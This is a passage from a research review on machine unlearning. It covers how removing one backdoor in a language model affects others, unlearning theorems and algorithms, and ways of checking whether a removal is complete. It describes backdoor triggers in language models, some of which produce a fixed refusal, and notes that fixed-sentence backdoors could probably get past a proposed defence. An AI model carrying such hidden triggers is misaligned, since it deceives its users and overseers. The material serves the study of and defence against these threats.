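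In Llama-3.1-8B, the control run left all the backdoors working, so ordinary further training did not remove them. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing "Bob" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual, and removing a language backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

General damage is an unlikely explanation. In five of the six models, removing a backdoor changed the scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most one point. In the smallest Llama model, the largest change was about two points.

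The fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they still worked nearly every time after any other type of backdoor was removed, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor changes parts of the model that other backdoors need, but removing the others changes too little to disable it. They did not test this explanation directly.

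Removing a backdoor learned at one stage of training also affected backdoors learned at another. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor learned in pretraining also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added later. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors. Lasnier and colleagues had already found that the French and German triggers in these models reuse existing language heads, and shared components like these could explain part of the transfer.

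The experiment shows that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable another. It doesn't show that one backdoor needs another to work. The French backdoor presumably works just as well in a model that never learned the German one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the other backdoors weakened more when Bouger and colleagues made the removal stronger by raising the learning rate or the share of texts containing the trigger. Which backdoors affect each other therefore depends on the removal procedure as well as the model.

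### Comparing the internal changes

Bouger and colleagues suspected that a removal spreads when it changes the model in much the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. To test this, they introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It starts with the output $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ of each attention head and each MLP, labelled $\ell$, at the last token of a text $x$. The shift caused by removing backdoor $i$ is

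$$d_i^{(\ell)}(x)=1-\cos\left(h_{\text{before}}^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_{\text{after }i}^{(\ell)}(x)\right)$$

To study backdoor $b$, they average this shift over a set $D_b$ of texts that end with the trigger of $b$. The result is one number per component. They then compare the removal of $i$ with the direct removal of $b$ by adding up the differences:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,b}=\sum_\ell\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D_b)-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}(D_b)\right|$$

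Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.2. If removing "Bob" shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0, the CASD is 0.8. Removing the German backdoor has the more similar effect, so it should be more likely than removing "Bob" to remove the French backdoor too.

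The measurements fit this prediction. Bouger and colleagues calculated the CASD and the remaining ASR at successive steps of each removal and found strong rank correlations between them. Their summary describes the correlations for the Llama and Qwen models as means, but for three of those four models the appendix gives the same figures as correlations over all backdoors pooled together. Averaging the appendix's separate correlations for each backdoor gives lower values for the small models:

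| Model | Correlation reported for the whole model | Average over individual backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.69 |

The lower averages for the small Llama and Qwen models are partly due to the lower-case backdoor, which those models had barely learned. The choice of distance can also matter. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the cosine with straight-line distance, the figure for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.904 to 0.725, although most of the other figures changed little.

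A high correlation doesn't show that similar internal changes cause the suppression, because CASD partly measures the suppression itself. The texts end with the trigger, so the components at the last token help determine whether the next word will be French. Any training that restores English must change some of these components, and so must directly removing the French backdoor. A low CASD could therefore result from the backdoor's failure.

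The order of events is somewhat better evidence. During a removal, the ASR of the other backdoor usually stayed high while the CASD fell, then dropped sharply once the CASD passed a threshold, so the internal change began before the behaviour changed. In Gaperon-8B, the threshold was higher for the backdoors from pretraining than for those added later.

CASD also ignores the direction of a shift. If two removals turn a component's output by the same angle in opposite directions, that component adds nothing to the distance between them. Bouger and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy and warn that a small distance doesn't mean the two models are equivalent.

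Bouger and colleagues' most important caveat is that all eight triggers have the same form, so a model trained to ignore one might learn to ignore any string of three odd words. The fixed-sentence backdoors are evidence against this being the full explanation, since they mostly survived even though their triggers have the same form. They also replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it. They point out that these two backdoors had little influence on each other to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about pairs with stronger effects on each other.

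The clean text contained no triggers, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns to ignore unusual words. A closer control would be to insert three rare words that had never been a trigger, keep the ordinary continuation, and train for the same 20 steps. If this also suppressed the French backdoor, the effect would come from the form of the trigger rather than from anything the backdoors share.

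Bouger and colleagues propose using this effect as a defence. Developers would plant backdoors they know about and then remove them, in the hope that any unknown backdoors disappear too. Judging by their results, an attacker could probably get past this defence with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence.

### Removing a theorem and everything that leads to it

Yang wants to use unlearning to test whether a model's ability to derive a scientific result depends on its memory of that result. A model that proves a known theorem may be reasoning or repeating a proof from its training data. If it can still prove the theorem after unlearning removes every memory of it, then it didn't need those memories to produce the proof.

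One researcher has proposed, but not carried out, an experiment that would unlearn a theorem and everything that leads back to it, which together form the forget-closure. The researcher would then check for leaks by rewording questions, testing the model's internal states in the style of amnesic probing, and trying to bring the knowledge back with a little training. After these checks, the model would try to derive the theorem again. The target could also be an algorithm, with hidden test cases replacing the proof checker.

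The hard part is knowing that the forget-closure is complete. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, formalised the problem for simple facts. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of logical rules, and $\Omega(K,R)$ everything that follows from them, known as the deductive closure. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

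$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

For example, suppose a researcher wants to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, it can still deduce the removed fact using a rule about families. The researcher must also remove either of those two facts. Wu and colleagues' test set has 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts they tried to remove, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts that could be removed to prevent this.

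One study tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), on four language models. It used an artificial world in which the researchers had written down every fact and rule. When used to remove a single fact so that it could not be deduced from others, the methods either left enough behind to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

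Nobody has such a list for a real model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, start from a fact, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, and prompt the model for related facts, looking for chains that lead from Ron to Ginny. An exhaustive search is infeasible, and the model's answers omit some of the facts it has stored, so they also decode names from its internal states. They then choose the set of facts that is easiest to remove and still breaks every chain they found, counting a fact as harder to remove the more confident the model is of it. The set is complete only for those chains, which the method limits to a maximum length. Making such a list for a theorem is harder still, because the ideas that support a theorem are not simple links between two names.

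Yang cannot adopt Wu and colleagues' standard in full, because the model can derive the theorem only if the axioms it is allowed to keep imply it. The forget-closure therefore has to remove the short derivations and leave a long one, and where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which searches a text for a string efficiently by using repetitions within the string. He would remove all the explanations that lead up to the algorithm, then have the model work it out by reasoning about those repetitions. The model may still remember the answer if the closure includes too little about repetitions, but the task may become impossible if it includes too much.

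### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of Yang's experiment with 20 well-known algorithms and three language models of 4 to 12 billion weights. They made each model forget one algorithm at a time using reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. A second language model gave the reward when an answer was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. The forget set contained questions about the algorithm but not the programming tasks that followed.

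In those tasks, the models had to write a program that was fast enough to need the forgotten algorithm or something equivalent. They could run code, and after each failure the unlearned model itself gave feedback on what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help:

| Model | Success without hints | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
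| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Before unlearning, the Gemma model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved almost all the tasks. After unlearning, nine of the 20 algorithms, including KMP, were not recovered by any model without hints. The algorithms that models did recover tended to rest on simpler ideas.

The models' successes are weak evidence that they can reinvent what was removed, because the unlearning was incomplete. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rediscovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 55.5% of attempts, but it still showed knowledge of the algorithm in 28% of its answers to direct questions. Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge may survive, so they treat the success rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent.

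Surviving memory is not the only source of error, since unlearning can also lower the success rate by damaging other abilities. Gemma's average score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and to 45.6% after it forgot how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression. It then failed every attempt to recover that algorithm without hints. The models did better with hints, which shows that they could still write suitable programs, but not that they could still search for ideas as well as before. A closer control would be to make the model forget a different algorithm of similar difficulty and then give it the same task.

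Zhao and colleagues also prevented four models from writing the algorithm's name, without any unlearning, and the average success rate fell by 23 points. So a model may fail simply because it has lost a cue that helps it recall the algorithm. Some of the failures after unlearning may have the same cause, since the training discouraged any mention of the target.

They conclude that current models have a limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. Their results concern small models, and the wider question that motivated Yang, whether AI can produce new results at all, has now been answered by other evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because one had a sign error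 in an argument that the other two relied on. An open problem has no published solution for a model to remember, so testing a model on one requires neither unlearning nor a forget-closure. Unlearning remains useful for a narrower question that open problems can't settle, which is whether a model needs one particular piece of knowledge to work out another.

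## How removal is verified

Zhao and colleagues could not tell whether their models had reinvented the forgotten algorithms or remembered them, because traces of the algorithms remained. Researchers need a standard for complete removal before they can rule out such traces.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal with a thought experiment. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer trained the same model on the altered date. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which date the model had learned. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, then

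$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for answers that a model can't guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real network, so researchers look for particular traces of the target. If they find a trace that a model without the target would not have, this proves that the removal was incomplete. Finding no trace is much weaker evidence that the removal was complete, because another check may find one.

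### Outputs, paraphrases and reworded answers

The easiest check is to run the forget set through the model again. A low score shows only that the behaviour has stopped on those inputs as they are worded.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether such a result carries over to new wordings. They taught nine small language models invented facts, used several methods to unlearn some of them, and selected the unlearned models that came close to a reference model on the training phrasings. On new paraphrases, these models' loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which means they gave those facts about 17 times the probability. Methods that train on a forgetting loss, such as gradient ascent and NPO, did especially badly, with 77 to 87% of their models failing a test on the new paraphrases.

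Answers can change their wording too, and an exact-match score then counts a surviving backdoor as removed. This error was large in the reproduction of Yu and colleagues' fixed-refusal experiments, where Llama and Qwen models had learned to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20 of Llama removed 95% of the backdoor, as measured by exact-match attack success rate (ASR). But 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that.", a refusal that exact matching does not count.

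A better score compares the share of good answers after the removal with the share expected from the same model without the trigger:

$$\text{behavioural ASR}=1-\frac{\text{good answers after removal}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

The language model Gemini 3 Flash sorted the answers to 256 new prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused. A check of 280 answers by hand put its accuracy at 95.4%. At layer 11, the best layer for Llama, 30.5% of the answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural attack success rate (ASR) was therefore still 54%, and the removal's apparent success fell from 95% to 46%. For Qwen, it fell from 75% to 28%. Even 46% is a generous estimate for Llama, because at layer 20 the removal's success works out at roughly 5%.

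The behavioural score is also ambiguous, because an answer can be bad if the backdoor still works or if the subtraction damaged the model. Refusals and wrong answers therefore need separate counts. The experiment also covers only one kind of backdoor in two models of about seven billion weights.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed from outputs, however careful, can show that knowledge has been removed from a network. Given any network that passes the test, one can add all the full model's internal features to its hidden layer and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, but anyone who reads the hidden layer can recover whatever information the full model held.

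Deleting the output unit for a category brings accuracy on that category to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 methods for making a small network forget the digit 3, including this one, and almost all of them brought accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. Accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish serious attempts at removal from a trivial one.

### Comparison with a reference model

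Most checks compare the unlearned model with a reference model, but one reference model is not enough because training results vary with the random start. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one category and used the variation among them as the acceptable range. They compared internal states with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures relative to one another. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements are the same. The table shows some of their results, including those for three unlearning methods for image classifiers.

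| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten category | Accuracy on the rest | Membership inference | CKA with the ten references, forgotten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.65% | 98.35% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Another reference model | 0% | 98.74% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 4.9% | 0.603 |

All three methods match the reference models on accuracy, but none comes close to matching their internal representations. SCRUB ended up further from the reference models than the full model was. A low CKA doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, only that the method did something different from retraining. Lee and colleagues found that CKA is poor at distinguishing language models that know a set of facts from models that don't, because unlearning can rearrange internal states without removing anything.

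Fixed thresholds are risky even when a reference model is available. Yang and Yeung initially required that an unlearned model's loss on retained facts rise by at most 0.5 nats, and that the model nearly match the full model's predictions after relearning the forgotten facts. Together with the paraphrase test, these limits rejected the reference model itself in 44 of 45 cases. Retraining the reference shifted the loss on individual facts by up to 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten, so a smaller difference between an unlearned model and its reference may be noise.

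When no reference exists, facts that no model ever learned can partly replace it. Yang and Yeung calculated how much higher the loss on each forgotten fact was in the unlearned model than in the base model, which had not yet learned any of the facts. They did the same for invented control facts that no model had been taught. If the differences for the forgotten facts rank systematically below those for the control facts, some knowledge remains.

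The controls must be numerous enough for the test to work at all. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. When an experimenter compares 20 unlearned models, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so no model could fail. With 16 controls the minimum is 1/4845, and the test rejected the full model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. However, the test still examines only outputs, and directly lowering the scores of the forgotten answers, without unlearning, was enough to pass the whole set of output tests in 12 of the 45 cases.

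### Membership inference

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data, usually from how confidently the model handles it. An unusually low success rate can itself be a trace of unlearning, though developers often treat a low rate as a sign of forgetting. In Yong and colleagues' results, the attack's success rate was 26.3% on the reference, 4.2% on Amnesiac and 4.9% on SSD. Those two methods had made the forgotten pictures look less familiar than pictures the network had never seen.

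*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that attacks tailored to each example are much stronger than the commonly used attacks that apply one rule to every example. It also reports that evaluations using the simpler attacks overstate how well unlearning protects privacy.

To verify an ablation, researchers need to test whether the model still knows a particular fact. As Deeb and Roger point out, even a strong membership inference attack estimates only whether a particular text was in the training data, and the model may have learned the fact from another text. Lee and colleagues' results show that membership inference and measures of internal removal can differ widely. On scales where 1 means a match with the reference, UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the target's score, got 0.09 for membership inference and 0.87 for internal removal.

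### Probes and the logit lens

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information an internal state carries, as long as it is compared with the accuracy a probe reaches when there is nothing to find.

That baseline can be high. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), a linear probe scored 83.3% on CIFAR-10 networks retrained without the target and 90.2% on networks that were only fine-tuned. Only the seven-point difference is evidence of incomplete removal. A small nonlinear probe raised the scores to 86.7% and 93.5%, so the linear probe had missed some information in both kinds of network.

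Backdoors give a clearer contrast if the trigger is distinctive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited the last layer of a backdoored classifier, then trained a new final layer on the features just before the edit. For a small patch like the yellow square, this brought the attack success rate back to 94%, compared with 1.5% when they did the same to a clean network. For a faint image blended into the whole picture, the rate was 100% for the backdoored network and 58% for the clean one. The second result is still evidence that the trigger survived, but more than half of the apparent recovery can occur without a backdoor.

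A probe may also detect something other than the behaviour being tested. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained probes to distinguish two contrasting versions of each prompt from the internal states of the language models QwQ and R1. Accuracy was 99% before unlearning and between 93 and 99% afterwards, so the states still differed between the two versions, as they might in almost any competent model. Probes meant to predict which prompts would make the original model give in reached an AUC of at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, where guessing gives 0.5, so probing these states can't settle whether the tendency to give in survived unlearning.

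For facts, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a more demanding probe that has to produce the answer in words. The probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, then is trained on one part of the forget set and tested on another. According to the paper, a model can fail every multiple-choice question while the probe still recovers the answers from the model's hidden states.

The logit lens is quicker than probes because it needs no training, but it can miss information that is still there, as it did with "historical fiction". Probes can adapt when unlearning changes how a state encodes a fact, but they examine only activations. If unlearning stops the model from looking up a fact, the fact may be missing from every state but intact in the weights. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU models, on which probes do poorly even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

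### Activation patching and the Unlearning Depth Score

Activation patching inserts one model's hidden states into a working model and uses the rest of that model, instead of a probe, to read them. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) uses this method to assess internal removal, measuring how much of the answer the full model can still recover from the unlearned model's hidden states.

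The first stage sets a baseline with the reference model. For forget-set example $i$, the full model reads the question and the correct answer, and the experimenter records the log-probability $s^{\text{full}}_{i,t}$ of each token $t$ in the key phrase, such as an author's name. At layer $l$, the reference model's states then replace the full model's states at the positions that predict these tokens. The baseline is the average drop in log-probability over the $T_i$ tokens:

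$$\Delta^{\text{ref}}_{i,l}=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left(s^{\text{full}}_{i,t}-s^{\text{ref}}_{i,t,l}\right)$$

where $s^{\text{ref}}_{i,t,l}$ is the log-probability after the replacement. A large drop means that the full model's state at this layer contained knowledge that the reference lacks. In early layers the drop is usually small, probably because later layers can fetch the answer again from the rest of the text. The score uses only layers with a drop above 0.05.

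The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_{i,l}$. If the knowledge has gone, these states should do as much harm as the reference's. If it is intact, they should do almost none. The layer ratio expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r_{i,l}=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_{i,l}}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_{i,l}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

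Clipping turns negative ratios into 0 and ratios above 1 into 1. The score for the example is an average of the ratios, weighted by the baseline drops:

$$\text{UDS}_i=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_{i,l}\;r_{i,l}}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_{i,l}}$$

and the score for the model is the plain average over examples.

Suppose a model has three layers with baseline drops of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.02, and the unlearned model's states cause drops of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.01. The third layer is below the threshold and doesn't count. The other ratios are 0.25 and 1, so

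$$\text{UDS}_i=\frac{2.0\times0.25+1.0\times1}{2.0+1.0}=0.5$$

An unweighted average would give 0.625. The weighted average is lower because the first layer held more of the knowledge and lost little of it.

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measures on the TOFU benchmark, using a Llama model with one billion weights. They first tested whether each measure could separate 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. UDS had an AUC of 0.971, and a score of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They then used 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods, to test how stable each measure was under four-bit rounding and one pass of relearning. A measure is stable under relearning if its score changes by the same amount as it does for the reference. The result includes only models that kept at least 80% of the full model's general ability and counted as unlearned by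 the measure being tested.

| Measure | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Truth Ratio (probability of correct against incorrect answers) | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Min-K (a membership inference attack) | 0.907 | 0.675 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the correct answer) | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.026 |

Output measures such as ROUGE lost most of their robustness under relearning, because the unlearned models recovered the answers much faster than the reference model learned them. UDS had already detected the knowledge behind those answers.

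The AUC is stronger evidence for scores at the ends of the scale than for scores in the middle. Each of the 60 models had either learned the forget set or never seen it, so the test doesn't show that a score of 0.5 means the knowledge is half removed. A model that had seen half of the forget set did score 0.496, but each fact was still either learned or unknown.

An average can also hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions with other answers, such as names and titles.

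UDS requires a reference model. The second stage alone doesn't, and it ranks unlearned models almost identically to the full method (a rank correlation of 0.994), but its scores have no fixed upper limit. Because of the clipping, UDS also can't distinguish complete removal from damage that goes beyond it. Like a probe, UDS is based on a model's states. If unlearning mainly changes the coefficients of an MLP's value vectors, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, the fact could be missing from the states, resulting in a high UDS, even though the weights still contain it.

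### Stability under quantization

Quantization, the rounding that weakened TULIP's forgetting, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A forgotten fact that returns after rounding must have survived in the weights. With $N$ bits, the rounded weight is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a group is 200, four-bit quantization uses a step $\Delta$ of 25. If unlearning has moved a weight from 10 to 12, both values round to 0, so the rounding undoes the edit. With eight bits the step is about 1.6, and the two values round to 9.4 and 12.5, which remain distinct.

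Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied this check to methods that protect retained abilities. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit rounding. On questions about news articles, the score of the model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 28.9 to 50.1 after rounding, while the reference model's score rose only from 33.1 to 36.0.

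A pass is much less informative than a failure, because it may show only that the edit was large. Gradient ascent without a retain term passed, scoring zero before and after rounding, but it had destroyed the model. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the most salient modules, the score for gradient difference on the Harry Potter books rose from 0.3 to 4.8 after rounding, compared with a rise from 2.9 to 33.7 without those changes. But the model's score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also made unlearning more stable by training small low-rank additions to the weights, though the side effects varied with the method and dataset.

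### The relearning test

In a relearning test, the experimenter briefly trains the unlearned model on some of the forget set and records how fast the behaviour returns. This training can restore knowledge that is still in the weights but no longer reaches the activations, which a probe would miss.

The speed of relearning is weak evidence by itself of whether a behaviour was removed. If the behaviour returns after five training steps, the weights may still encode it, or five steps may be enough to teach it to any competent model. Only the same training on a model that never learned the target can separate these explanations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this control for their edited backdoor. One training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images restored an attack success rate of 76 to 100%, depending on the trigger, while a clean network stayed at 1 to 2% after the same step.

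Results on natural categories show why the control is necessary. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) try to restore a forgotten category without any real images. They generate random internal states, select those that the final layer classifies with low confidence, label them as the forgotten category and retrain only the final layer. After this retraining, networks that had never seen the category reached an average accuracy of 46.7% on it on CIFAR-100, and 80% in one case. The features they had learned from other categories were evidently good enough to distinguish it.

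Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's result. If $R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten category and $R_r$ is 1 minus the loss on the others, the relearning score and its excess are

$$\text{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},\qquad \Delta\text{RS}=\text{RS}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{RS}_{\text{reference}}$$

Suppose an unlearned network gains 60 points on the category and loses 5 on the rest, for an RS of 0.74, while the reference gains 47 and loses 8, for an RS of 0.62. The unlearned network looks highly recoverable, but only the 0.12 difference between the scores suggests that it retained something.

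Deeb and Roger avoid the problem of speed by training and testing on different facts. They divide the forget set at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, unlearn both, retrain the model on $T$ and then ask about $V$. In one dataset, the facts are the years of twentieth-century events, and knowing some of the years shouldn't help with the others. If the answers to $V$ come back as well, the retraining has undone a suppression that covered both parts. They measure

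$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the full model after retraining}}$$

Even after complete removal, a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time on average, so if the full model scores 75%, the ratio of accuracy after removal to accuracy before can't be expected to fall below one third.

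The design allows much longer retraining than an ordinary relearning test because the model never sees the answers in $V$. The facts must be independent, which is hard to arrange for a theorem or a skill. The design also doesn't suit a backdoor with a single trigger, which has no second, independent part to test.

Slow relearning can have causes other than removal. Some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, and a badly damaged model may learn everything slowly. Researchers can help rule out these causes by trying several learning rates and by training the unlearned model on an unrelated new fact to see whether it still learns at a normal pace.

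### The minimum an ablation study should report

A study that draws conclusions from an unlearned model should report at least the following:

- Scores on the forget set and on wordings that no training step used, with reworded, wrong and garbled answers counted separately, alongside scores on retained abilities.
- The same scores for the full model and for several reference models trained from different random starts.
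- An internal test at every layer, compared with the references. Patching suits facts in language models that share a common origin, and a newly trained final layer suits classifiers.
- A relearning curve for the unlearned model and the references, with identical data, learning rates and numbers of steps.

For language models, a four-bit rounding test is worth adding because it takes little compute and a failure is strong evidence against removal. Membership inference is optional unless the study is about privacy.

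All of this is practical for a planted backdoor in a small classifier, because a reference network takes no longer to train than the original. For knowledge that a large language model acquired in pretraining, nobody is likely to train even one reference. The best substitute for the relearning curve is then to retrain the unlearned model on some of the targeted facts and test it on others that are independent of them. Patching can still rank several unlearned models, but it can't show that any of them has completely lost the knowledge.

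## When unlearning hides a behaviour instead of removing it

Patching and relearning tests give indirect evidence of what an unlearned network still contains, but in a very small network, researchers can inspect the weights directly. Kodama and colleagues did this with two-layer networks and found the supposedly erased concept almost intact after both gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction.

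### Networks whose weights can be read

Each network receives a list of true and false values and decides whether they satisfy a logical formula. The real formulas have at least four brackets, but a shortened example is

$$(a\wedge b\wedge c\wedge d)\vee(e\wedge f\wedge g\wedge h)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the right answer is "yes" whenever all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the output toward "yes". Others push it toward "no" when the true variables don't complete any clause. We can therefore tell from the weights which clauses the network has learned, and each clause can stand for a concept.

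Kodama and colleagues made such networks forget one or two clauses by gradient ascent, task-vector subtraction, or distillation. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one on examples of the remaining clauses. They chose settings that stopped a network from recognising the target clause but let it still recognise the others. Then they retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when each one again recognised 80% of the target examples. The table gives the median number of epochs this took.

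| Method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (only 46% of runs recovered) | 9 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 10 | 14 (83% of runs recovered) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | No run recovered | No run recovered |

No two clauses in these formulas share a variable, so examples of the other clauses contain no information about which variables were in the target clause. If retraining on those examples brings the target clause back, the network must have kept it in its weights.

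However, the 80% criterion counts only correct "yes" answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer "yes" to everything would also meet it. The distilled networks are evidence against this explanation, because they had the same retraining and never recovered the target clause when retrained on the other clauses. But they didn't recover it when retrained on the mixture of all clauses either, although the mixture included the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding doesn't easily accommodate another clause, so the distilled networks may have resisted retraining partly because their encoding is rigid.

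When clauses shared variables, retraining on other clauses restored the target in 83% of runs after gradient ascent, in every run after task-vector subtraction, and in 6% of runs with distilled networks. Real concepts also overlap, so even when retraining on other data restores the target, the result needs to be compared with that of a network that never learned it.

Kodama and colleagues then asked how retraining on other clauses could restore the target. The erasure might be so slight that almost any disturbance undoes it, or retraining might specifically reverse it. For each neuron and clause, they compared the change made by retraining, $d_f$, with the change that separates the erased network from the original, $d_0$. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

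$$\text{parallel fraction}=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

Suppose erasure lowered each of a clause's four weights by 0.2. The fraction is 1 if retraining raises them all by 0.1, and 0 if it raises two by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1. Random changes to four weights would give about 0.42 on average. The measured averages were 0.91 to 1.00 after task-vector subtraction and 0.71 to 1.00 after gradient ascent, so Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding.

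The fraction supports reversal only in combination with the recovery. It has no sign, so lowering all four weights by a further 0.1 would also give 1. The variables of a clause are also interchangeable, so training probably tends to move their weights together, which would make the fraction high whatever the cause. Retraining moved the other clauses' weights about as far as the target's, so it did not single out the target.

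### Backdoors that return after five epochs

In larger networks nobody can read the clauses off the weights, but retraining can still serve as a measurement. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers that various defences had cleaned of a backdoor. They trained each one for five epochs on 1,000 images. Most were ordinary images, and the number with the trigger was less than 1% of the number the attacker had used.

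Every defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a low level, but the backdoor quickly returned after retraining on 1,000 pictures. For two of the best defences, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and a fine-tuning method called FST, ASR rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from the same retraining, so the 1,000 pictures were not enough to teach it from scratch.

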